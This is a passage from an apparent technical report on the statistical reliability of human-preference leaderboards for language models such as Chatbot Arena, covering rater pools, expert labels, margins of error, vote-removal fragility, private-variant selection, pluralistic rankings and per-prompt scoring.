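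Because Petrova and colleagues knew each participant's background, they could correct for an unbalanced pool of raters. Their version of the Bradley–Terry model gives every AI model a general score plus adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. They then averaged the adjustments, weighting each group by its share of the census population. An anonymous website cannot do this because it has no record of voters' backgrounds.

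Arena's public data include the language of each prompt. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this to check how often two language groups preferred opposite models. For the five most disputed pairs of models, two randomly drawn groups disagreed 42% to 47% of the time, usually with English on one side and a language such as Chinese, Polish or Russian on the other. These are the extreme cases, and small groups would also disagree about half the time by chance if the two models were equally good. Better evidence comes from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which non-English groups preferred by a substantial margin to Claude Opus 4 Thinking, the stronger model overall.

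Votes may differ between languages because a model's quality varies by language, rather than because speakers have different tastes. If a model writes clumsy Polish, Polish speakers who vote against it are reporting a fault that English speakers never saw. Whether the cause is quality or taste, the Polish votes are the better guide for someone choosing a model for use in Poland.

PRISM reduces this problem because nearly all its conversations were in English. Its participants, born in 75 countries, scored replies from 21 models that have long been superseded. According to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among those from Asia, and PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans. The rankings also varied noticeably between random samples of 100 people, so these largest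 shifts are probably partly due to chance.

Participants also chose their own topics, and topic affected the results. One small open model, Zephyr 7B, did well in conversations about controversial subjects and poorly in unguided ones. Under the same ranking method, OpenAI's GPT models did much better in Chatbot Arena's votes than in PRISM. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the voters, because the prompts also differed and PRISM had instructed its models to answer in 50 words or fewer.

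Preferences also vary widely within countries. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each everyday prompt, participants chose among four answers, three of which the researchers had selected to express different values. To someone struggling with a loss, for example, one answer might offer religious comfort and another secular advice. The researchers found wide variation in all five countries, so recruiting a few people from each would not capture the range of opinion there.

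Ordinary preference data may understate such differences because raters choose between answers that are too alike. In 60% to 80% of cases, a model asked for four separate answers produced none that leaned towards traditional values, or none that put security above self-expression. A religious rater and a secular rater who see two secular answers can only vote on other qualities, such as clarity. Their votes may agree even though they would have chosen different answers from a wider selection. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked a model to write four answers expressing diverse values, the share of sets that included a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%.

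### When expert labels are the better standard

The case for trusting experts over crowd workers is clearest in machine translation, because a rater can check a translation against the original. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) re-examined a claim, based on ratings by bilingual crowd workers, that machines had matched human translators. It cites an earlier project, covering 11 languages, in which crowd workers scored machine translations higher than professional translators did. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professionals who could see the whole document mark the errors in translations from leading systems. The resulting ranking differed substantially from the crowd workers' ranking, and the professionals clearly preferred human translations.

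Health advice also contains errors that ordinary readers miss. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare pairs of answers in their own fields. One dietitian objected that an answer about diabetes should have warned of the dangers of a ketogenic diet. A psychologist rejected an answer that gave a user a probable diagnosis based on a couple of vague symptoms. Psychologists also often preferred shorter answers because too much information can worry or overwhelm a client.

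An LLM judge may reproduce lay preferences better than expert ones. In the same study, GPT-4 agreed with lay raters 80% of the time in both fields, but with dietitians only 64% of the time and with psychologists 60%. Each field had 25 items and the rates are all multiples of 4%, so the gap may amount to four items for dietitians and five for psychologists.

Jha found a smaller difference in the same direction on MultiPref. Three judges (two Qwen models and Google's Gemma 4) agreed with the crowd's label more often than with the experts', by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. Those figures cover only items where a judge gave the same verdict in both answer orders. Across all items the differences were 2.2 to 4.3 points, and for two of the judges the interval included zero. The cause is unknown, but developers may have trained these models on crowd preferences. A developer who validates a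 judge against crowd labels will probably report a slightly higher score than one who uses expert labels for the same items.

People with professional qualifications still vote on style. MedArena works like Arena but admits only clinicians. In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,571 of their votes, 153 of which came with a written reason. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and only about a fifth concerned accuracy. Clinicians may have had little need to mention accuracy when both answers were correct, and some did catch serious errors, including a journal reference that did not exist.

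Formatting also influenced the clinicians, perhaps more than Arena's visitors. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text multiplied an answer's odds of winning by 1.88 (95% interval 1.35 to 2.74), compared with 1.02 on Arena in 2024. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may favour persuasive but wrong answers. Half the votes took less than 55 seconds, which leaves little time to check a treatment recommendation.

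By contrast, the Berkeley students in the 2024 study did not need to be specialists in each topic, because they looked up the facts. Their advantage over the crowd may have come mostly from this checking. No study here separates the effect of checking from that of expertise, though a researcher could do so by asking lay raters and specialists to label the same items with and without a search engine.

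Agreement among experts partly tests whether they share a standard. In the health study, dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time and psychologists 72%, while MultiPref's experts agreed on only half the items. There is therefore little reason to treat a single MultiPref expert's label as ground truth. But experts can agree because their training gave them the same tastes, so high agreement does not prove they are right.

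Written criteria may not provide the missing standard either. In the business-proposal study, Lin and colleagues asked nine experts how they assigned scores, then used the answers to adjust a language model that predicted those scores. Adding the stated criteria to facts about the expert's background made the predictions less accurate for seven of the nine. The experts wrote their criteria after scoring the proposals, so they may have been rationalising. Alternatively, the method may have used the information badly.

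Some questions need more than one pool of raters. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers to patients' questions. The ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. The sample is tiny, but the same conflict arises with the blue-sky explanation, where a physicist might reasonably prefer the more accurate answer and a parent the simpler one. The physicist can better judge whether the explanation is true, and the parent can better judge whether an eight-year-old will follow it. If they are asked only which answer is better, each has to decide how much weight to give accuracy and clarity.

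## How few votes can decide the top places

Even if the same kinds of people went on voting on the same kinds of prompts, a ranking would still depend on which votes happened to come in. Suppose a model wins a share w of n decisive votes. The standard error of that share is √(w(1 − w)/n), and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. For two closely matched models, it therefore takes

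n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.02² ≈ 2,400

votes to know the win rate to within 2 percentage points. That is still a margin of 14 rating points, and halving it takes four times as many votes.

On Arena a model is compared with many opponents, but similar arithmetic applies to its score. If the opponents' scores are well established and the matches are close, the 95% margin after n votes is roughly ±681/√n points. (The standard error is 2/√n in log-odds. Multiplying by 174 converts it to rating points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives the margin.) The formula gives ±10.4 for 4,273 votes and ±4.7 for 20,779, and Arena lists two models with those vote counts at ±10 and ±5.

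Even millions of votes can be too few to separate models with very close scores. On 22 November 2026, Arena's ranking for software and IT prompts drew on 3.1 million votes, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon by one point, which corresponds to a win rate of 50.14%. Establishing a difference that small would take about 460,000 votes between those two models alone, and hardly anyone using the models would notice it.

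### What random votes do

Careless votes make the job harder because, as in the earlier coin-toss example, they narrow the gaps between models. If a model's true win rate is w and a share r of votes is random, its recorded win rate is

0.5 + (1 − r)(w − 0.5).

If a fraction r of votes is random, a model's margin over 50% is multiplied by 1 − r, so showing that two close models differ takes 1/(1 − r)² times as many votes. With a fifth of votes random, that is 1/0.8² = 1.56 times as many. Detecting a true 52% win rate would then take about 3,750 votes instead of 2,400.

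Large gaps shrink by a greater proportion. A 90% win rate falls to 82%, which cuts the lead from 382 points to 263.

Random votes can also change the order if they make up a larger share of the votes on some models than on others. Suppose model A truly beats a common set of opponents 60% of the time and model B beats them 58% of the time, which puts A 14 rating points ahead. Suppose also that many visitors stop reading A's answers because they are long, so 30% of the votes on A are random, compared with 5% of the votes on B. A's recorded win rate is then 57.0% and B's is 57.6%, which puts B 4 rating points ahead although nobody was biased against A.

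Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested how random votes affect rankings, using about 55,000 public votes from Chatbot Arena that covered 64 models. They replaced some of the labels with random ones and tracked three models. When 10% of the labels were random, Llama 2 13B rose from 39th place to 34th, Mistral 7B fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama 2 7B stayed at 21st.

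The replacement added less error than the scores already contained, even though it produced a shift of five places. In a close match, a random label differs from the original about half the time. Replacing a tenth of n labels therefore moves a win rate by about √(0.1 × 0.5/n) = 0.22/√n, compared with an ordinary standard error of 0.5/√n. The three models together appeared in less than 10% of the votes, or fewer than about 1,900 each on average, so a typical score had a margin of error of at least 16 points before the replacement. The two models also moved in opposite directions, as they would by chance. The experiment mainly shows that scores in the lower half of the ranking were close together.

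Zhao and colleagues could not say what share of real votes is careless, because nobody had measured it. Such votes are also hard to find. The researchers asked four computer-science undergraduates to compare answers to open questions, such as how to improve education, with clear guidelines and unlimited time. The students' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 across the qualities and pairs of models they judged. A filter that removed votes that differed from the majority would throw out many of these students' honest judgments.

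Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing each visitor's overall ranking of the models instead, because people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which models are better. This works only for visitors who vote often enough to produce a ranking. Dishonest votes are a separate risk, and they do more damage than the same number of random votes when they all favour the same model.

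### Removing the most influential votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model ranks first. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so they used an approximation.

They first fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes, then estimate how much the gap between the first and second models would change if each vote counted slightly less. The effect depends heavily on how surprising the vote was. If the fitted scores give a model a 95% chance of beating a weak opponent and it loses, the vote lowers the model's score by an amount proportional to 0.95, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equal opponent.

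Next, the researchers sort the votes by their effect on the gap and remove those that do most to keep the leader ahead. They then refit the model without those votes and check whether the order has changed, so every reversal they report is real. The method can still miss a smaller set of votes that would change the order, because several votes may matter together even if none has a large effect alone. For a dataset of about 50,000 votes, the search takes less than three minutes on a laptop.

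The table includes two sports datasets for comparison. The "top group" is all the models that share first place because no other model's interval lies wholly above theirs.

| Dataset | Votes or games | Removals that change the leader | Share of total | Removals that change the top group | Leader stays first after random 1% removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | 29 | 77% of trials |
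| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% | – | 100% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% | 125 | 100% |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% | 160 | 100% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% | 25 | 100% |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.2% | – | 100% |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% | 92 | 100% |

Labels from an LLM judge were no more robust overall. On Chatbot Arena items, removing 9 of 49,938 such labels changed the leader.

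The top two models in the Chatbot Arena data were versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. In both decisive votes, the second-placed version lost to a much weaker model. It lost to Vicuna 13B on a question about how to write Python classes that people could install as a package, and to StripedHyena-Nous 7B on a request for challenging C++ projects for a student's CV. GPT-5.1, a later model, rated GPT-4's answer clearly better both times. Vicuna's answer broke off abruptly, and many of StripedHyena's projects had little to do with C++.

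Tamara Broderick, an MIT professor and co-author, told The Decoder that such voters may have "mis-clicked or weren't paying attention" (*Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*). That is plausible, but the method selects surprising votes, so it would find odd ones in any large dataset. If both votes were mistakes, removing them made the ranking slightly more accurate.

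### A near-tie, or a weak ranking?

The two-vote result is less alarming because the two GPT-4 versions were nearly tied. We can estimate the gap between them from the random removals. Removing 1% of the votes at random shifts the measured gap between two models by about a tenth of its standard error, because √0.01 = 0.1. These removals changed the leader in 23 of 100 trials. A normally distributed shift exceeds 0.74 standard deviations in a given direction 23% of the time, so the gap was only about 0.74 × 0.1 ≈ 0.07 standard errors. Removing 0.1% of the votes changed the leader in 3% of trials, which implies a gap of 0.06 standard errors.

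With a gap that small, the top-ranked model had about a 53% chance of being the better one. An ordinary confidence interval would also have shown that first place was uncertain, so the two votes are surprising only to someone who had assumed it was settled.

The evidence for a lead can be strong even when removing a few votes would reverse it. Suppose i beats j in 5,200 of 10,000 votes. That win rate is four standard errors above 50%, which is strong evidence that raters prefer i. Yet if we remove 401 of i's wins, or 4% of the votes, j comes out ahead. With a million votes and a 50.1% win rate, i is still two standard errors above 50%, but removing 0.2% of the votes reverses the lead. The share of votes that must be removed measures how narrow the lead is. It is a poor guide to how likely an error of that size would be, because every mistake would have to favour the same side.

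The number of models also matters. The gap between the top two models depends mainly on votes that involve at least one of them. If models appeared equally often, each of Chatbot Arena's 64 models would take part in about 3% of votes, and each of MT-bench's six in a third. The gap would therefore depend on about a tenth as large a share of all votes in Chatbot Arena as in MT-bench. Having so few models probably contributes to MT-bench's stability, along with its expert raters and careful questions.

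To check the effect of close competition, the researchers removed the second-placed GPT-4 and all its votes. The leader then lost first place only after they dropped 38 more votes. When they also removed the models in third to fifth place, they had to drop 63. This supports the near-tie explanation, although 63 votes is still only about 0.1% of the total.

Huang and colleagues argue convincingly that the usual confidence intervals don't make their test redundant. Those intervals assume that the votes are independent draws from the population of interest, but on a public website one person may cast many votes, and next year's visitors may ask different questions. A lead that depends on 0.1% of the votes could disappear with a slight shift of that kind, or if different people did the rating. The test is therefore useful for finding narrow leads, although it doesn't estimate how often they will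 be reversed.

### From score intervals to rank intervals

Most readers look at ranks, but a narrow interval around a score can still allow a wide range of ranks. The following figures are for six models on Arena's text leaderboard.

| Rank | Company | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 1,526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Google | 1,522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Meta | 1,511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
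| 9 | Google | 1,497 ± 4 | 62,675 | 4–20 |
| 21 | Google | 1,487 ± 3 | 132,181 | 13–31 |
| 24 | Moonshot | 1,485 ± 10 | 3,995 | 9–50 |

The model in 21st place had more than 130,000 votes, but its true rank could be anywhere from 13th to 31st because many competitors were within a few points of it. On another Arena leaderboard with fewer votes, the top-ranked model had 605 votes and a margin of ±25, and the third-ranked model could have ranked anywhere from first to eleventh.

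Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. It finds those spreads by checking whether the models' separate score intervals overlap, which is simple but doesn't match the usual 95% standard. If two models each have a margin of ±5 points and their errors are independent, the margin for the difference between their scores is √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7 points. Someone who chose these two models in advance could therefore call an 8-point gap significant, even though the separate intervals overlap until the gap reaches 10 points.

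The text leaderboard had 427 models on 22 November 2026, so ranking one model means comparing it with 426 others. If all the models were equally good and each comparison had a 5% error rate, about 21 of the others would wrongly appear better or worse. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 426, which raises the required gap from 7 points to about 14. Arena's 10-point threshold is therefore stricter than necessary for one pair but too lenient for a whole leaderboard.

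Several methods from 2026 address this. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) starts with intervals for the differences between models' scores, made wide enough that all of them contain the true differences at once with a chosen probability, such as 95%. A model's best possible rank is then 1 plus the number of models that are clearly better. Its worst is the total number of models minus the number that are clearly worse. Finding the possible ranks of one model requires joint intervals only for comparisons involving that model. Finding them for every model at once requires joint intervals for all pairs, which makes the rank ranges wider. With 427 models, there are 90,951 pairs.

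*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses such ranges to decide which models belong in the top k. A model is in the top k if its worst possible rank is k or better, and outside if its best possible rank is worse than k. Any other model is undecided. If we apply this rule to Arena's rank spreads, the first two models in the table are in the top three. Any of the six models in third to eighth place could take the remaining spot.

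Methods that estimate ranks by resampling can miss the true ranks when models are truly tied. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, simulated leaderboards with known true ranks. One common method draws many new samples from the existing data, ranks the models in each sample and reports the range of ranks. Its intervals covered the true ranks 98% of the time without ties, but only 66% when some models were equally good. A method that tested each pair of models and corrected for the number of comparisons covered the true ranks 98% of the time even with ties.

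The problem arises partly because any chance lead in the original data carries over to the new samples. One of two equal models may keep coming first, which makes the order look settled when it isn't. Neuhof and Benjamini simulated benchmark scores rather than votes, and Arena calculates its rank spread differently, so the 66% doesn't apply to Arena directly. But near-ties are common at the top of Arena's leaderboards, so resampling its votes to estimate ranks could cause the same problem.

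### Picking the best of several noisy scores

Intervals like these also assume that nobody chose a score because it was high. Suppose a company submits ten identical copies of a model under different codenames. Each score has a standard error of 6 points, which corresponds to about 3,400 votes. The scores will differ by chance, and the highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the company publishes only the best result, the model will look

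1.54 × 6 ≈ 9 points

better than it is. The boost grows slowly with the number of copies, from about 3 points with two to 12 points with 27 and 13 or 14 with 50. More votes reduce it, because they reduce the standard error.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that some companies were in a position to benefit from this. Its researchers combined several sources covering 2 million Arena battles and 243 models. On the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, they found 27 unreleased models from Meta, ten from Google, one from the smaller company Reka, and none from academic laboratories. Meta's models appeared shortly before it released Llama 4, whose customised Arena version later caused complaints. Companies did not have to publish the scores of the versions they abandoned.

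Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and supplied models for an experiment. The researchers submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B model without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. The researchers also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

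The 17-point gap between the identical copies is about what we would expect from sampling error. Each score had a margin of about 21 points, so their difference had a standard error of about 15. The 38-point gap between the two larger versions is about 2.2 standard errors, which suggests that at least part of it was real.

The researchers also simulated the benefit of testing many versions. They report a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. The 50-point gain would require the versions' scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points. Sampling error alone would be that large only if each version had fewer than 200 votes. So if the versions received thousands of votes, most of the simulated gain came from real differences between them.

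### Arena's reply

In its reply, Arena disputed both the size of the effect and the charge of favouritism. It noted that the two identical copies had overlapping intervals, so their scores were consistent with equal quality. In its simulation, private testing raised a score by about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula above gives about 14 points for the same case, so Arena's estimate is reasonable for identical models.

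A technical note by Arena, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the critics' simulation mixed up two effects. Choosing the highest-scoring version exaggerates the model's quality if the scores differ by chance. But if one version really is better, the company should choose it, and benchmarks are partly meant to help with that choice. The note also says that the critics chose the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily, and that this choice determined the result.

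The distinction is sound, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint. A company that can test 27 versions is more likely to find one that voters like than a company that tests one, and some of its advantage may come from style rather than substance. Eleven points can also move a model up several places. On 22 November 2026, the model in thirteenth place on the text leaderboard had 1,496 points, according to Arena. Another 11 would have tied it with the model in fifth.

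Arena's second argument, that the boost fades as the site collects new votes after a model's release, is also correct, but the fading takes time. Suppose a company chooses the best of 27 identical versions after 2,000 votes on each. The chosen version's score is about 16 points too high at first. Another 2,000 votes on that version halve the error to about 8 points, and reducing it to 2 takes about 16,000 votes in total. The error is therefore largest around the release, when a company is most likely to advertise the score.

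Arena said it would mark a model's score as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release, if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel. The label would warn readers while scores were most inflated, but about half of the original boost would remain when the label came off. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends stricter rules. Arena would publish every score, including those of abandoned versions, and limit how many versions each company could test at once, with a suggested limit of three. With every score published, readers could correct for the boost themselves, because they would know how many versions the company had chosen from.

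The two sides also disagree about access to private testing. The critics call it an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies. Arena says it published its rules in March 2024, any developer may submit as many versions as capacity allows, and large companies submit more because they build more. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, including those that handle images. Open rules can still produce unequal results if smaller developers don't know they may submit several versions, or have only one to submit.

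Companies also received very different numbers of votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of the data and Google's 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%. Arena objected that open models accounted for 40.9%. The two figures differ mostly because the 8.9% leaves out models such as Llama and Gemma, which anyone can download but whose makers don't release everything needed to reproduce them. Adding the paper's estimate of 29.7% for those models brings the total for open models to 38.6%.

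Extra votes could help a company in two ways. It can train on the prompts its models receive, and the critics found that adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on the ArenaHard benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%. As Arena pointed out, that benchmark uses 500 fixed prompts and an LLM judge, so the result doesn't show that the model would have gained as much with human voters. More votes also narrow the margin of error around a score. On their busiest days, the most heavily sampled Google and OpenAI models appeared in 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for Reka's. If those rates lasted, Reka's margin of error would be about three times as wide after the same number of days. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, but this also means it takes longer to score a lesser-known model precisely.

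## When one score per model does not fit the votes

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that one score per model holds for every voter and every prompt. When that assumption fails, the scores may even imply the wrong odds for particular pairs of models. More votes narrow the margins of error around the scores, but they can't correct the assumption.

### Two populations, one ranking

Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) show in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* how an average can hide disagreement among users. They imagine six models, a to f, and two populations of users.

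| Population | Share of users | Order of preference, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Divided | 60% | a b c d e f |
| Divided | 40% | f e d c b a |
| Varied | 10% each | abcfde, cbdfea, cdafbe, aebfdc, bedfac, adefcb, adefbc, bcefad, bcefda, acdfeb |

For every pair of models in either population, 60% of users prefer the one whose letter comes earlier in the alphabet. For instance, a comes before b in six of the ten varied orders. The two populations therefore produce the same pairwise results, so the Bradley–Terry model ranks a first and f last in both.

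Suppose that each user tries the top three models and keeps the best. This works well in the varied population, where 50% of users prefer a, 30% prefer b and 20% prefer c. They all rank f fourth, so none of them would have chosen it. In the divided population, f is the favourite of 40% of users, but it is in last place overall, so they try only the three models they like least.

The scores don't fit the pairwise results either. If a beats b at odds of 1.5 to 1 and b beats c at the same odds, the formula implies that a beats c at 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time. The true figure is 60%. The fitted scores are a compromise, under which a would beat b about 53% of the time and f about 66% of the time. An analyst could notice this misfit, but it would look the same in both populations.

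Two votes from each person would distinguish the populations, but one vote from each would not, however many people voted. In the divided population, everyone who prefers a to b also prefers b to c, while in the varied one only half of them do.

### Local stability

Haghtalab and colleagues want a ranking in which any large group with similar tastes finds something it likes near the top. They adapt a condition called local stability from the theory of committee elections. The top k models are locally stable if, for every model outside them, the share of users who prefer that model to all k is at most

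1/k.

The idea is that with three places, a third of the users have a fair claim to one. In the divided population, 40% of users prefer f to all of a, b and c, so the top three fail. A ranking is locally stable if its top k models pass for every k. The order a, f, b, c, d, e would be locally stable because everyone's favourite is in the first two places.

That order puts f second although it loses to every other model by 60 to 40. A reader who took second place to mean "second most popular" would be wrong. In this example, no single ranking can both represent the groups and show average popularity.

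The proposed mechanism fills the k places in rounds, starting with about half of them. An algorithm searches for a lottery over sets of models, weighted so that few users would prefer any one outside model to a set drawn from the lottery. It then selects the set in the lottery that satisfies the most users. A set satisfies a user if they like their favorite model in it at least as much as their favorite in a quarter or more of the lottery's draws. The next round fills about a quarter of the places for the users who are still unsatisfied, and so on.

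Each round leaves at most about a quarter of the remaining users unsatisfied, while the number of places to fill halves. In the first round, the share of satisfied users who could still prefer a given outside model to the chosen set is at most 1/(k/2 × 1/4) = 8/k. Each later round adds at most half as much as the one before, so the total is at most

8/k × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 16/k,

plus a small allowance for sampling error. To build a whole ranking, Haghtalab and colleagues select sets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more models and list the new members of each set in turn. This raises the limit to 64/k. For a top ten, 64/k is more than 100% of users, so the guarantee rules out nothing at the part of the list that most people read.

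In simulations, the mechanism did much better than its guarantee. Haghtalab and colleagues simulated users from a public set of 2025 Arena votes. They could not use the existing votes directly because the mechanism chooses which models to show a user partly from that user's earlier votes. They took the top 20 models, ranked them separately in each of the 20 largest prompt categories, and treated each category as a cluster of users with similar but not identical rankings.

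When the orders within clusters were very similar, the Bradley–Terry ranking failed the test for the top four and the top five. With moderate variation, it failed only for the top five, and with wide variation, it always passed. Two versions of the new mechanism passed for every k in all three conditions.

The category rankings suggest why Bradley–Terry failed. A March 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in the two largest categories, which contained 30% of the simulated users, but only sixth overall. That share is more than a quarter but less than a third, which fits a failure that starts at the top four. The harm to these users was probably slight, because their clusters' second choices were the later Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of ChatGPT-4o, which held the top two places overall. Local stability counts how many users would prefer another model, but not how much better off they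 would be with it.

The mechanism also assumes that each user has a fixed ranking of models and always votes by it, but in the earlier repeat test with chatbot answers, people made the same choice only 68% of the time. A user may also have good reason to prefer one model for code and another for poems. Haghtalab and colleagues suggest treating the task as part of the user's identity, so that such a user would count as two.

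Each of those users would then have to vote several times. In sample runs, the median simulated user made 24 comparisons with one version of the mechanism and five with the other, but the second version needed about twice as many users. Few visitors have voted 24 times. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) found that only 115 of the 13,383 users in an older public set of Arena data had voted at least 25 times.

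### Near-copies of the same model

Scores can rank two models correctly and still give the wrong odds of one beating the other. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested the odds between related models on 1.8 million Arena votes cast from April 2023 to August 2024. For example, the results of Meta's Llama 3 70B and the smaller Llama 3 8B against the same other models imply that 70B should beat 8B in 60.3% of votes, a lead of 73 rating points. In 7,797 decisive votes between the two, 70B won 64.7%, a lead of 105 points. The difference is far too large to be sampling error.

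To measure the effect across all models, Bakshi and colleagues added a multiplier, k, to the gap between two scores:

log-odds that i beats j = k × (s_i − s_j).

(This k is not the number of places in a top-k list.) They set k to 1 for unrelated models and estimated it for three kinds of related models. The estimates were 1.37 for versions of the same model (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76), 1.26 for different sizes from the same generation (1.14 to 1.34) and 1.12 for other models from the same lab (1.01 to 1.19). A k of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%.

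These estimates leave out ties, which were more common between related model versions (44% of votes) than between unrelated models (35%). Handling ties differently changes the size of the effect, just as it changes measured agreement.

| Votes and treatment of ties | Versions | Sizes | Same lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24, ties dropped | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| 2023–24, ties as a third outcome | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
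| 2023–24, ties as half a win each | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| 2025, ties dropped | 1.23 | 1.21 | 1.16 |

Arena counts ties as half-wins, so the third row is closest to its practice. The 2025 data contain far fewer votes, and each of the three estimates could be 1 or very close to it, but they do point the same way. Timing is an unlikely explanation, because k hardly changed when Bakshi and colleagues gave every model a separate score for each week.

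One possible explanation is correlated noise. Suppose an answer's appeal in a given vote is the model's score plus a random amount. Two versions of one model tend to produce similar answers, so their random amounts are often similar too and largely cancel out in a comparison. The voter then decides on the few details that differ, and the better version wins more often. If the random amounts have a correlation of ρ for related models and ρ₀ for unrelated ones, then

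k = √((1 − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ)).

With ρ₀ = 0, a k of 1.37 corresponds to a ρ of 0.47. In the 2025 data, votes were indeed more decisive when two models' answers used similar wording. Adding the family labels hardly improved the prediction there, though it still helped in the 2024 data.

Lasting differences among voters could produce the same pattern. Suppose everyone prefers Llama 70B to 8B at odds of 1.83 to 1, which gives the observed 64.7%. Suppose also that another lab's model is as good as 8B apart from style. Half the voters like the Llama style enough to multiply the odds that they prefer either Llama model to the other lab's model by 3.5, while the other half dislike it enough to divide those odds by 3.5.

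Against the outsider, 8B wins 78% of votes from the first half and 22% from the second, or 50% overall. 70B wins 87% from the first half and 34% from the second, or 60.4% overall. An analyst who saw only these results would expect 70B to beat 8B in 60.4% of votes, close to the 60.3% in the real data. Taste for the Llama style affects votes against the outsider but not votes between 8B and 70B, which share that style.

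Bakshi and colleagues cannot tell these explanations apart. Personal rankings would be useful if voters have lasting tastes, but not if the cause is noise that changes with every vote. Repeated votes from the same people would help distinguish the two, since someone who likes the Llama style should keep choosing Llama models over other labs' models. Differences among prompts could produce the same effect as differences among voters, but letting scores vary across 20 topics did not remove it.

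Correcting for related models barely changes the leaderboard. In the 2023–24 data, the corrected and original orders had a rank correlation of 0.9999. Scores moved by 2.2 points on average and by 8 at most, and no pair of closely related models swapped places. About 89% of votes were between unrelated models, so these votes largely determine the order. The correction matters when someone uses the scores to estimate how often a new version of a model beats the old one.

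### A ranking for each kind of prompt

If models have different strengths, one remedy is to rank them separately for each kind of prompt. Arena does this for categories such as coding and mathematics. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) found that rankings differed substantially across categories in Arena data, and presented a tool that lets readers choose and weight the prompts that matter to them.

Ranking models in a narrow category requires many votes overall, because only a small share of them fall in that category. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimate that a stable ranking for SQL, a language for querying databases, needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes. SQL accounted for only 0.6% of Arena's prompts, so getting that many would require between 500,000 and a million votes across all prompts.

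Even 5,000 votes may be too few to tell good models apart. If they are spread evenly across 130 models, each model appears in about 77 of them, and the earlier formula gives its score a margin of error of at least 78 points. Reducing the margin to 10 points for just 34 models would take about 79,000 votes on SQL prompts, which would mean collecting about 13 million votes on all prompts. A category for one kind of SQL query would need even more.

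Small categories can also make differences look larger than they are. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) fitted separate rankings of 52 models by language and task, using groups with as few as 50 votes. They counted a vote as "covered" if at least one ranking gave the winner a high enough chance. They report that five of these rankings together cover more than 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking, but they tested the rankings on the same votes they had used to fit them. At least one of five random orders with wide gaps between models would also pick the winner in 1 − 0.5⁵ = 97% of votes. The 96% is therefore not evidence of five distinct groups, although languages may well differ, as other Arena data suggest.

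Prompt-to-Leaderboard trains a language model to read a prompt and predict a score for every competitor, instead of using separate categories. The usual Bradley–Terry formula then converts those scores into the odds that one competitor beats another on that prompt.

Frick and colleagues started with small open models and replaced the layer that chooses the next word with one that outputs a score for each of 130 competing models. They trained these modified models on up to 1.5 million Arena votes. Votes on one prompt can improve predictions for similar prompts, so votes on other programming questions can help predict preferences on a question about joining database tables. To rank models for a set of prompts, the researchers calculate expected win rates across the set and fit ordinary Bradley–Terry scores to them.

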